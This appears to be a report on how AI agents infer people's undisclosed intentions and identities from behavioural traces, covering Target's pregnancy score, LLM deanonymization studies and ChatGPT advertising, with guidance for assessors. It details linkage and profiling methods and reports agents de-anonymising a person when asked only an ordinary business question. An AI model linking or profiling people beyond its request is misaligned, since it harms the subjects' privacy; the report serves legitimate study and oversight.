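# How AI agents infer people's undisclosed intentions from scattered behavioural data, and how to judge and limit it

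## Intentions, traces and what an assessor must decide

An AI agent is a language model that completes a task by taking its own steps, such as searching, opening pages and using tools. With enough access, it can combine small records of what a person has done and infer plans that the person has not yet told anyone about. Retailers made such inferences from customer data well before they had language models, and the best-known case comes from the American chain Target.

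### What Target inferred

In 2002 two marketers at Target asked a newly hired statistician, Andrew Pole, whether he could work out that a customer was pregnant even if she did not want the company to know. According to *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times Magazine article, Target wanted to reach expectant parents in the second trimester, before other retailers did. New parents change their shopping habits, and because American birth records are usually public, retailers start advertising to them as soon as the baby arrives.

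Pole began with women who had told Target they were pregnant by giving their due dates on its baby-shower registry. He looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. They bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and some time in the first 20 weeks they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. When they suddenly bought a lot of scent-free soap and extra-big bags of cotton balls, along with hand sanitiser and washcloths, it suggested that the birth was close. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date within a small window. He then scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database and got a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

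The project certainly existed, since Pole described it in October 2010 in a keynote at Predictive Analytics World, an industry conference. According to *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014), the talk caused no controversy. The details of the method come from Duhigg's interviews with Pole and other employees. Target replied that almost all of Duhigg's statements contained inaccuracies but declined to say which. Duhigg gives no error rate for the score. The one figure in his article that looks like a measure of accuracy, an 87 per cent chance of pregnancy, is for a shopper whom an employee invented as an illustration.

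Most people remember the article for one anecdote. A man walked into a Target outside Minneapolis, angry that the company had sent his daughter, who was still in high school, coupons for baby clothes and cribs. When the manager rang a few days later to apologise again, the father apologised instead, because his daughter was due in August. Duhigg heard this from one employee who took part in the conversation. Nothing in the article connects the coupons to Pole's score, and Eric Siegel, who founded the conference, told Piatetsky that the model very likely never identified her. Siegel also argued that Target disguised its baby advertising by placing lawn mowers next to nappies so that the selection looked random, and that such a mailer would hardly have alarmed a father. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Duhigg does not say when the disguise began, and an undisguised mailer may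 have gone out first.

Kaiser Fung, a statistician, had a more mundane explanation, which was that Target mixed the coupons because it knew many of the women receiving them were not pregnant. Only a small share of shoppers is pregnant at any moment. This share, measured before looking at evidence about any individual, is called the base rate. When it is low, even a good score will wrongly flag many people. The one startling correct prediction in Minneapolis doesn't show how many wrong predictions were behind the same mailing.

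### The terms

Each purchase in Pole's data is a behavioural trace, a record left by something a person did. Posts, visits, clicks and calendar entries are traces too. Most traces record ordinary things that many people do, such as buying lotion.

Linkage means establishing that separate records, some of them anonymous, belong to the same person. Target did this with a code called the Guest ID. When a shopper used a credit card or a coupon, mailed in a refund, called the help line, opened an email or visited the website, the company attached the record to her code. Aggregation means combining records that reveal little separately into a set that reveals more, as the 25 products did. An assessor should judge linkage and aggregation separately, because a system can be good at one and poor at the other. A retailer cannot use even a perfect purchase history to market to someone it cannot find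 again, and it learns little from a firmly identified customer who buys only socks.

Attribute inference means concluding a fact about a person, such as an illness or income, that the records do not state. An undisclosed intention is a plan that a person has formed, or is forming, but has not shared with the party inferring it. If a pregnant woman has told her whole family that she means to buy a cot next month but has not told Target, the plan is still undisclosed to Target.

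Strictly, then, Target's model performed attribute inference, since pregnancy is a present fact. But the marketers wanted to predict shopping, and Siegel calls pregnancy a "surrogate" for it. Inferences about plans often work this way, through an attribute that makes certain plans likely.

The subject is the person an inference is about, and the user is the person or organisation the agent works for. It matters a good deal whether they are the same person.

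### How an intention differs from a trait

A guess about a stranger's name or income is already true or false, and there is probably a document that would settle it. No such document exists for a plan to resign in May, so an assessor has to wait until May to see whether the subject resigns.

Even then, the evidence is hard to interpret because people change their minds. An employee may sincerely intend to resign, then get a pay rise and stay. An agent that had inferred the plan would be right about the intention but wrong about the behaviour. An agent can also predict behaviour correctly when there is no intention to infer. Target sent sunscreen coupons in July to customers who habitually bought swimsuits in April, which could work even on people who had no plan to buy sunscreen. A test that counts only what people went on to do therefore measures how well an agent forecasts behaviour, which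 overlaps with inferring intentions but is not the same. Unlike a stored date of birth, a stored inference such as "about to move house" may be false within a week because plans change.

The most consequential difference is that other people can act on a person's plan before that person does. Target's whole purpose was to act early. Suppose an employer concludes that someone is about to leave and passes her over for promotion. She may leave because of it, and the employer's records will then show a correct prediction. If she never meant to leave, she has no obvious way to prove it, and she may never learn that the employer made a prediction about her.

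### Who wants such inferences

Advertisers want to know what people are about to buy, employers want to know who is about to quit, and police forces want to know who will offend again. Siegel's book on predictive analytics discusses the employer and police cases alongside the pregnancy case, in a chapter on privacy and civil liberties. An insurer would like to know what risks an applicant intends to take, and an investor would pay to know that a chief executive is preparing to resign. A stalker wants to know where someone will be on a given evening. AI assistants also need to anticipate their users' plans to be of much help.

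Intelligence agencies have the same interest and more data. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 investigation focused mainly on the United Kingdom, concludes that agencies appear to be using AI to map relationships, track and predict movement, and identify targets. The campaign group inferred this from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements, so the investigation is better evidence of what the agencies want than of how well these uses of AI work.

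The same inference can help or harm someone depending on who receives it, and a test of accuracy would not measure the difference. For example, a woman may be planning to leave a violent partner and have told nobody. An assistant working only for her might infer from her calendar and flat-hunting that she intends to move at the end of the month, and remind her to redirect her post and change her passwords. If her partner had an agent that reached the same conclusion from the same traces, he would learn how long he had to stop her.

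### The intention economy

In *Beware the Intention Economy* (December 2024), Chaudhary and Penn forecast a market in data that signals what people intend. Doc Searls coined the phrase "intention economy" in 2006 for a marketplace that customers would drive, according to *from attention to intention economy*, an essay from the design agency Huge. Chaudhary and Penn gave it a darker meaning. Websites in the attention economy sell advertisers a few seconds of a person's notice, while companies in the intention economy would sell early signs of what that person is going to do, such as which hotel or candidate they will choose.

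They expect language models to make this possible because people tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search box, and because a chatbot can reply, using flattery and friendliness to draw out someone's plans and then influence those plans. In an example from the University of Cambridge, where both researchers work, an assistant remarks that its user has mentioned feeling overworked and offers to book the cinema ticket they had talked about. A network of bidders is behind the suggestion. The researchers therefore forecast both a trade in inferred intentions and the steering of those intentions for whoever pays.

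Chaudhary and Penn described all this as an aspiration of the industry, and some of the early signs they cited were weak evidence of it. They cited a 2023 appeal by OpenAI for data expressing human intention, remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, and Apple's App Intents, a framework that connects apps to the Siri assistant and can suggest a user's next action. But programmers have long used "intent" to mean the command a user wants a program to execute, and suggesting that someone open their calendar is very different from auctioning people's plans.

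The commercial evidence from 2026 is stronger. OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT early in the year. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* promotes the ads as a way for businesses to reach people "as they explore, compare and decide what to buy".

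EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are selected. Software turns the context of a conversation into search queries and embeddings (numerical representations of that context), and uses them to look up possible ads. A language model trained for the purpose then interprets the chat and nominates candidates. The model infers intent across several turns of conversation, and the placements go to auction, as Osmundson reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). Some bids now come through outside firms. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes advertisers setting budgets and placing bids in Magnite's and PubMatic's software. This is fairly close to the brokered bidding that Chaudhary and Penn had in mind.

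It falls short of their forecast in one important way. Advertisers pay to reach people who seem to have a certain plan, but OpenAI does not give them the plan itself. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers cannot see the queries OpenAI's system writes, and that the company has no plans to report results prompt by prompt. There is less evidence of steering. OpenAI has built ad selection to run separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's replies, though the reason EconoTimes gives is to keep a fault in the advertising service from delaying an answer. In September OpenAI also began testing what its *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents, which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. The businesses that sponsor these agents have an obvious motive to use them to steer people.

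Shopping is a small part of what people bring to chatbots, as *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel* (Southern, 2026) reports. Other conversations concern symptoms, legal trouble and private circumstances, and some of this material is shared more widely than users suppose. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the web interfaces of 42 chatbot platforms and found that 21 passed conversation titles to third-party trackers, while nine passed on users' prompts word for word. Many also sent trackers the user's email address, which can link a conversation to a person. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) studied nine prominent services on web and mobile and found that several disclosed titles, prompts or screenshots, often with a persistent identifier attached. With a title such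 as "Leaving a job while pregnant", a recipient hardly needs to infer anything further. Neither study measured what recipients conclude from the data.

Data flows in the other direction too. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, the security blogger Buchodi (2026) traced an identifier that OpenAI ties to a ChatGPT account and then receives back from advertisers' websites, along with details of the page the person is viewing. Buchodi reproduced the mechanism on one phone and checked it against traffic from 1,029 hostnames. The test shows that OpenAI can connect browsing to an account, but not that it infers anything from the connection. The token Buchodi captured included a field recording that the user had allowed analytics.

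### The assessor's questions

Target needed a registry of women who had volunteered their due dates and a department of dozens of analysts to predict one thing about its own customers. Callie Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, told TIME that sorting so much data used to take a great deal of manpower and time, but that AI works too fast for either to be much of a constraint. Her remark appears in EPIC's *How AI Is Changing What Companies Know About Their Customers*. An agent also doesn't need a customer list to start from, because a user can ask it what one particular person is about to do.

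Anyone who has to approve such an agent, or set limits on it, can take the questions in this order:

1. What can the agent infer? This depends on which traces it can reach, whether it can link them to one person, and whether it gets from attributes to plans.
2. How reliably does it do so? The misses count as much as the hits, and a low score does not end the assessment, because people act on wrong inferences too.
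3. Is the inference appropriate? Contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy is the flow of personal information in line with the legitimate norms of its social context, offers a way to answer.
4. Is it lawful? Pole saw that this was a separate question when he told Duhigg that "even if you're following the law, you can do things where people get queasy".
5. What limits work? A limit has to change what the agent collects, concludes or discloses. Target's lawn-mower coupons changed none of these for the company: it still held the score, and the women were simply less likely to notice.

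## How an agent gets from scattered records to a plan

Suppose Dana works in a firm of 10,000 people, plans to resign in the spring and has told nobody there. Her manager asks an AI agent whether she is about to leave. The agent has to gather traces of what Dana has done, link them to her, propose plans that would explain them, and weigh those plans against each other. It can then search for evidence that distinguishes between the most likely plans before it reports to the manager or acts on its conclusion. Agents often merge or repeat these steps, but an assessor should check each one, because if the agent mistakenly links a stranger's forum post to Dana, the resulting finding will look just like good evidence to the manager.

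Dana is invented, but employers could buy this kind of prediction before language models. hiQ Labs, an American analytics company founded in 2012, used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from public LinkedIn profiles. It analysed them with a proprietary algorithm and sold the results as a product called Keeper. According to the US appeals court ruling in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (Ninth Circuit, 2022), Keeper "purports to identify employees at the greatest risk of being recruited away". The case was about access to the profiles, so the court did not need to decide how often Keeper was right.

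### Gathering and linking the traces

Gathering is the easiest step to observe if the agent logs its searches, the pages it opened and the accounts it could read. The log won't show whether each record reflects something the subject did. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads a person's emails or screenshots and writes short statements about that person, each with a confidence score. In one test, 18 participants fed it their last 200 emails. One of them found that the system had treated a phishing email from a stranger as a sign of the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. The researchers warn that attackers could plant false conclusions this way.

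Another participant said the emails in the account did not represent their life. An agent that reads only public pages about Dana also sees only part of her life. It may find her conference talks but not the mortgage that keeps her in her job.

Old traces also cause errors, because plans change. Shaikh and colleagues' system allows for this by rating how quickly each statement will go out of date. If Dana marked her profile as open to offers two years ago and forgot about it, an agent that ignores dates will treat the setting as current.

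Linking records is harder to check. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages. A language model first extracts clues to a person's identity from their posts, such as a job, a hobby or punctuation habits. Software then turns these clues into embeddings and finds the most similar candidates. Next, a model reasons over this shortlist. The last stage assigns confidence scores so that the system can decline to guess when they are low. The researchers also gave an agent web search and let it do the whole job by itself, and it often succeeded.

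They point out that the difficulty depends on the number of candidates and on the chance that the right person is among them. If that chance is very low, almost any guess will be false. Most of their experiments assume that a true match exists, which is the best case for an attacker. The manager's agent can't assume this. It may find an anonymous forum account whose owner lives in Dana's city, has the same job and complains about a boss, but if Dana has never used the forum, the account belongs to somebody else. An assessor can test for this error by giving the agent subjects who have no second account and counting how often it reports a match.

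Doubt about whether a record is Dana's should also weaken whatever the agent concludes from it. Suppose a complaint is ten times as common among employees who plan to leave as among those who don't, and there is an even chance that someone other than Dana wrote it. If that other person was as likely to write it as an employee who is staying, the complaint multiplies the odds that Dana is leaving by only about 5.5. An agent that decides the account is "probably hers" and then treats it as certainly hers will multiply those odds by ten.

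### Proposing plans that would explain them

Computer scientists call the next problem plan recognition. Early systems treated it as logic and asked whether the observed behaviour was necessary or sufficient for a goal. Later ones used probabilities, but somebody had to specify how likely each action was under each goal, or estimate this from a large dataset. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, replaced the dataset with an assumption, which is that people tend to choose efficient means to their ends. An observer who can work out what a fairly efficient person would do to reach each goal can then reason backwards from the actions to the goal. With "plan" in place of their "goal", the rule is:

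P(plan | actions) ∝ P(actions | plan) × P(plan)

The term on the left is the probability that the person has the plan, given what the observer has seen them do. P(actions | plan), the likelihood, is how probable those actions would be if the person had the plan. P(plan), the prior, is how probable the plan was before the observer saw anything. For an employee like Dana, the base rate is a sensible starting value. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two right-hand terms for every candidate plan, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

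Baker and colleagues also include the person's surroundings in every term, because an action is evidence only when compared with what else the person could have done. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through a maze and judged which of three marked goals it was heading for. When the dot went around a wall instead of through a gap in it, people thought one goal less likely, because a dot heading there would have used the gap. Similarly, a training course suggests little about Dana's plans if her employer requires everyone to take it.

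The models in these experiments predicted people's conclusions well. One that allowed the dot to change its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ratings, against 0.82 for one that assumed a single fixed goal. A crude rule that looked only at the dot's latest move reached 0.96, so the full model helped mainly on the awkward paths. But these correlations measure agreement with human observers, and the dots had no actual intentions, so the experiments are good evidence about how people attribute goals and much weaker evidence that the attributions are true.

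The paper also explains why it is easy to infer too elaborate a plan. If a woman walking down a street turns and runs the other way, she may be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Any behaviour fits infinitely many goals, and a more elaborate goal can always fit it better, because the observer can add a planned stop for every detour. The prior counters this by giving elaborate plans a lower probability before the observer sees any behaviour. A single detour on the way home is weak evidence of a planned stop, but if someone passes through the same spot from several different starting points, they probably mean to go there.

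Researchers using Bayesian models often had to write the list of possible plans by hand, as Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham point out in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025). A language model can write the list instead. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that automates inverse planning in this way, though the system sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question.

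Leaving out a hypothesis does more harm than including an irrelevant one. If the agent considers only that Dana is joining a competitor or starting her own company, the two probabilities must add up to one, so it will report that she is leaving regardless of what she has done. The manager's question makes such a list likely. An assessor should ask to see the hypotheses and check that they include the mundane ones, above all that Dana has no plan to leave.

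### Weighing the plans

Suppose 2 per cent of the firm's 10,000 employees plan to leave. That makes 200 leavers and 9,800 stayers, or odds of 1 to 49. The agent finds four public signals about Dana. Each has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among leavers than among stayers. If 40 per cent of leavers rewrite their professional profile and 10 per cent of stayers do, that signal's ratio is 4. The table shows how the probability that Dana plans to leave rises if the signals are independent.

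| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Probability that Dana plans to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Before any signal | | 2% |
| Rewrote her professional profile | 4 | 7.5% |
| Connected with several recruiters | 3 | 20% |
| Spoke at an industry conference | 2.5 | 38% |
| Earned a new certificate | 2 | 55% |

The four ratios multiply to 60, which turns odds of 1 to 49 into 60 to 49, a probability of about 55 per cent. None of the signals would justify much suspicion by itself.

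Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent among leavers and also among stayers, meaning that within each group one signal does not make another more likely. Dana's signals probably overlap, because people who are about to speak at a conference tidy up their profiles, and recruiters approach speakers. One invitation to speak can therefore produce three of the four signals in somebody who is happy in her job. If the overlap reduces the combined ratio to 15, the odds are 15 to 49 and the probability is about 23 per cent. An agent that multiplies anyway will then report a probability more than twice as high as it should be, even though each signal in its report is correct.

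Suppose that 200 of a company's 10,000 employees plan to leave, and that the full pattern appears in 30 per cent of leavers and 0.5 per cent of stayers, a ratio of 60. The agent correctly flags 60 people, wrongly flags 49 and misses 140 leavers. An employee it does not flag still has a 1.4 per cent chance of planning to leave, only slightly lower than the 2 per cent rate for all employees. If the pattern appears in 2 per cent of stayers, the ratio falls to 15, and the agent finds the same 60 leavers but wrongly flags 196 people.

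A bad base rate does as much harm as overlapping evidence. If only 0.5 per cent of the firm plans to leave, a genuine ratio of 60 means the probability that Dana plans to leave is about 23 per cent instead of 55. An assessor should ask which base rate the agent used and where it came from. If the agent never chose one, its number is probably closer to an impression of how suspicious the signals look than to a probability.

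Likelihood ratios are just as easy to misjudge, because a trace can seem revealing even when many people leave it for ordinary reasons. LinkedIn lets members update their profiles without notifying their contacts. According to the law firm Goodwin (2022), LinkedIn argued in the hiQ case that members often choose this option so that their employers won't notice changes ahead of a job search, but the Ninth Circuit found little evidence for that claim. The court also recorded that about 20 per cent of active users who updated their profiles between July 2016 and July 2017 had used the option. Even if every job-seeker among them used it, it would be only five times as common among job-seekers as among updaters in general.

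### Searching for evidence that separates the plans

A search is useful if its result would be likely under one plan and unlikely under another. If the agent is deciding between "Dana is leaving" and "Dana gave a talk", a fifth sign of professional activity won't help, since both explanations predict it. The date of the conference might help, because the talk is a weaker explanation for her rewritten profile if she rewrote it four months later.

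An agent can also keep searching until it has enough to support the conclusion it started with. If it looks for a sign of the plan and doesn't find it, that absence is evidence against the plan and has a likelihood ratio below one. Suppose half of leavers and a fifth of stayers ask colleagues for public recommendations, and Dana hasn't asked for any. That absence has a ratio of about 0.63, and if it is independent of the other evidence, it lowers her probability from 55 per cent to 43 per cent. An assessor can use the search log to check whether the agent counted such absences, and can ask of each search which result would have lowered the probability. If no result would have, the search collected more information about Dana without testing the plan.

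Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, studied an agent that decides how much to look up. In their simulated town, a user might ask "where is Lin Wei?" when they want to know whether she is free to talk. The agent rates the gap between the literal question and the likely need, and uses the rating to cap how many hidden facts it looks up. On 100 such questions, the agent scored 0.80 for addressing the unstated need, against 0.73 for an agent without this step.

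The gap score was a poor guide to where searching would help, because the questions with the largest gaps gained the least. It was mainly useful for deciding whether to search at all, and the agent did better when the researchers kept the cap but ignored the agent's suggestions about which facts to look up. Human raters also found its answers less factually accurate than those of the simpler agent. Li and colleagues conclude that their system makes more claims and that its lookups leave a larger share of them unsupported. Lin Wei is also the subject here. The agent could look up the user's mood and unspoken goals to guess what she wanted.

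### Reporting or acting

The agent's report to the manager should separate what the agent found from what it guessed. Shaikh and colleagues give an example in which someone views a friend's wedding invitation. The claim that the person is invited gets a confidence of 1.0 because the invitation is on the screen, while the claim that they need to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4. If the agent writes only "she is preparing for a wedding and needs a suit", the manager can't see that difference.

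Some agents go on to act. Gumbo, an assistant that the same researchers built on their system, looks for ways to help and decides whether each suggestion is worth an interruption. It estimates the probability P that the person will find the suggestion useful, the benefit B if they do, the cost C₁ of an unwanted interruption and the cost C₂ of staying silent when the suggestion would have helped. It interrupts when the expected value of doing so is higher than that of staying silent, which works out as:

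P > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂)

The rule is reasonable for Gumbo, because its user is also its subject and bears the consequences of its mistakes. For Dana, the result depends on whose interests the agent counts. Suppose the manager scores a correct warning at +5, a false one at −1 and a missed leaver at −4. The threshold is then 10 per cent, and Dana is above it even at 23 per cent. The calculation leaves out the promotion she might lose. In Gumbo, the language model also estimates the benefits and harms, so an assessor should ask to see those estimates as well as the probability.

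### What language models add

Most of these steps predate language models. Target's analysts went through several of them with shopping records, but they needed structured data. A language model can read a forum post or a screenshot as it is, and Shaikh and colleagues' system worked from emails, replies and attachments without anyone deciding beforehand which details mattered.

A language model also doesn't need training for each new question. Andrew Pole had to start with women who had given Target their due dates, and he would have needed a new group with known answers for a different question. The manager can ask a language model about Dana's resignation today and her health tomorrow. This is convenient, but it removes a safeguard, because the company may have no known cases to check the answers against. A company that trains a model on known cases can hold some of them back and count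 the model's errors on them.

An analyst or investigator used to choose each next search. An agent chooses on its own, so nobody can list in advance everything it will read about Dana. Running an agent is also cheap. Lermen and colleagues paid between $1 and $4 for each profile their agent tried to identify. At that price, the manager's firm could investigate all 10,000 employees for $10,000 to $40,000. For the weighing step, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues paid one or two cents per puzzle to use OpenAI's models (*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, 2026).

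Agents make the base-rate problem worse because they are cheap enough to use on a whole firm. Screening everybody means starting from a prior of 2 per cent for each person, whereas an employer who has to pay an investigator will usually pick someone already under suspicion, for whom the prior may be well above that. Most of the people whom screening exposes to a wrong conclusion would never have attracted an investigator.

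### Why a fluent explanation is not a calibrated probability

An agent's probabilities are calibrated if events it rates at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. Language models can write a persuasive case for almost any plan, so it is easy to mistake a persuasive case for strong evidence.

Gusmão and colleagues gave four models planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks, with a list of possible goals and between 10 and 100 per cent of the actions someone had taken towards one of them. Each model scored every goal and then explained its scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 included the right goal among its top choices in 47 per cent of puzzles when given a tenth of the actions, and in 79 per cent when given all of them. The older GPT-4o scored 44 per cent with a tenth of the actions and 45 per cent with all of them, and did worse in between. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, rose from 67 to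 97 per cent, close to the 99 per cent of a conventional algorithm. The figures for a tenth of the actions overstate how well the models identified the goal, since GPT-5.4 named more than four goals on average at that level.

The explanations often failed to account for the scores. One GPT-4o explanation relied on the false premise that no goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. In other cases, its explanations included the relevant facts, but its scores didn't reflect them. All four models were overconfident when evidence was sparse, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first goal listed. The prompt asked for scores before explanations, so the explanations could not have guided the scores, and the researchers leave open whether the reverse order would help. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well solve more of these puzzles. But the puzzles were easier than Dana's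 case because the right answer was always on the list and every observed action was genuine.

One remedy is to have the language model estimate likelihoods and do the arithmetic outside it. Gelpí and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a scenario in which someone walks past a Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed and turns back to the Chinese one. The sensible conclusion is that this person likes Japanese food best, Chinese second and Mexican third. When GPT-4o estimated how likely each move was under each of 20 hypotheses and the researchers combined the estimates using Bayes' rule, the right hypothesis got a probability of 48 per cent. It got 1 per cent when they asked GPT-4o for the probabilities directly, and 12 per cent when they asked for step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt. Two other prompting methods increased the probability assigned to a preference for Chinese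 food, which the person ended up eating.

This corrects how the evidence is combined, but the likelihoods still come from the language model. *AutoToM* reports that these can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar, as "leaving for a competitor" and "leaving for a start-up" are. Checking the logic with a theorem prover, software that tests whether conclusions follow from premises, has a similar limit, because it can confirm that a conclusion follows from an intention but not that anyone has the intention. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had agents play a word game in which they infer who holds the odd word out, and gave some of them a prover. Those agents won 17 per cent of their games as the odd player, about a quarter more than agents that inferred intentions without it. However, the game forbids lying, and real subjects can lie.

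A language model can also rate its own confidence. Shaikh and colleagues had their model rate its confidence in each statement it made about a participant on a scale of 1 to 10. Participants judged 76 per cent of the statements about them correct, including every statement with the top rating. The researchers measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Their system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 it would have got by rating every statement 76 per cent likely. A version that could not look up its earlier conclusions was almost as accurate, at 73 per cent, but scored 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every statement a 50 per cent chance.

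Those participants could at least say whether a statement about them was true. To check the agent's estimate for Dana, an assessor would need records of employees from an earlier period, both those who stayed and those who left, with the records ending before any of them resigned. The assessor could then count how many of the people the agent rated near 55 per cent went on to leave, though some of those who stayed will have intended to leave and changed their minds.

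## Testing whether an agent can identify and profile people

An assessor can test linkage and attribute inference now because the answers already exist, whereas nobody can check the agent's guess about Dana's resignation until spring.

Most linkage tests report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of identifiable people whom the agent correctly identifies. If an agent looks at 100 identifiable accounts, names the owners of ten and gets nine right, its precision is 90 per cent. Its recall is only 9 per cent, but it has still identified nine people.

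### Matching accounts to people

Lermen and colleagues tested their web-searching agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and handles from a summary of each user's activity, and the agent had to identify the user from that summary. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest.

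The researchers accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify than those of people who openly put their LinkedIn address on a forum. They argue that testing on such people inflates only the recall, because a well-calibrated system should not make wrong guesses more often about people who are more guarded. But the experiment could not test whether the system stays calibrated on people who write more carefully.

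The same researchers ran larger tests without live web search. In one, the system started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to pick out each person's account from about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99 per cent precision, it found 45 per cent of them. The researchers also adapted the algorithm that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, and it found 0.1 per cent. Comparing embeddings alone found 4.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the shortlist. At 90 per cent precision, recall fell only from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000.

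The system did much worse when it had less information. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films, split each person's posts between two sets of communities, and reduced them to film reviews. At 90 per cent precision, the system rejoined only 8.5 per cent of the halves. It rejoined 3 per cent for users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48 per cent for those who had mentioned at least ten. When the researchers instead split users' comment histories by date, with a year's gap between the halves, the system could use everything people had revealed about themselves, and it rejoined a third of the histories at 99 per cent precision.

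### When there may be no match

All of these figures assume that a match exists, which the manager's agent can't take for granted. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision falls when some subjects have no match. In simpler notation, it is:

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of subjects who have a match. Of those subjects, T is the share the system matches correctly, and F is the share it matches to the wrong person. N is the share of subjects without a match for whom the system reports one anyway.

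Suppose T is 50 per cent and F and N are both 5 per cent. With the agent's skill unchanged, precision is 91 per cent if every subject has an account, 50 per cent if one in ten does, and 9 per cent if one in a hundred does.

The researchers tested their system on about 5,000 users with a match and 5,000 without, then used the formula to project its performance at other base rates. They report a recall of at least 9 per cent at 90 per cent precision even if only one user in 10,000 has a match. The sample is too small to support that claim. At that base rate and recall, a single false match among the 5,000 users without a match would cut precision to about 4 per cent, so the result depends on the system making no false matches. Even if it made none, its true false-match rate could be as high as 0.06 per cent, which would bring precision below 2 per cent.

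### Real searches without an answer key

In December 2025, after redacting some details, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people about their use of AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, looked at the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. An agent with web search then tried to find the publications. It reported high confidence for seven interviews, and Li accepted six of those matches after comparing the transcripts with the papers. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

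Finding a paper does not always identify the scientist who was interviewed, because a joint paper has several authors. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews. It named 11 scientists, and they accepted nine of those identifications. They rejected the other two because the transcripts contradicted the scientists' academic profiles. Comparing a transcript with a profile can't fully confirm an identification, since two members of the same laboratory may fit the same description. The researchers acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study.

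Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also confirmed six scientists, though they could not tell whether these were the same six as Li's, because neither team publishes names. They also used search logs that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They removed histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate. This rate can't be generalised to all search histories, because the researchers picked these 40 for their clues. A correct match would link every query in the history to a named person, including any about illness, debt or a family crisis.

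The researchers' last set, 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, yielded one identification. They could check only this case against a known list, because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people.

Searches like these are realistic, but the people in them never agreed to take part. Some of the scientists had admitted doubting their technical skills or had criticised colleagues. The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic asking it to withdraw the data and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Even if that consent was adequate for publication, it probably didn't extend to letting researchers work out who the participants were.

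### Linking people without being asked

Ko and colleagues also built tests with known answers. They sampled 1,000 users from the Netflix data and gave an agent a few of one user's film ratings, after altering some of the scores and shifting the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to find that user's record. With eight ratings, GPT-5 and the older algorithm both succeeded 99 per cent of the time. With two, GPT-5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time. The researchers compare this with 56 per cent for the algorithm, although the algorithm reached 60 per cent with a more forgiving date setting. Claude 4.5 averaged 53 per cent with two ratings and varied widely between samples, so only GPT-5 beat the algorithm on this test.

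The more important test for ordinary workplaces is their benchmark, InferLink. Each case has two invented tables of ten people. One table identifies the people in it, the other is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five kinds of information, such as product categories or the number of refunds, but no names or account numbers. The researchers varied the request but kept the tables the same. In one version, the user asks an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables. In a third, the user names the person to find.

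| Share of 60 cases in which the agent identified the shared person | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business question | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who appears in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a named person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

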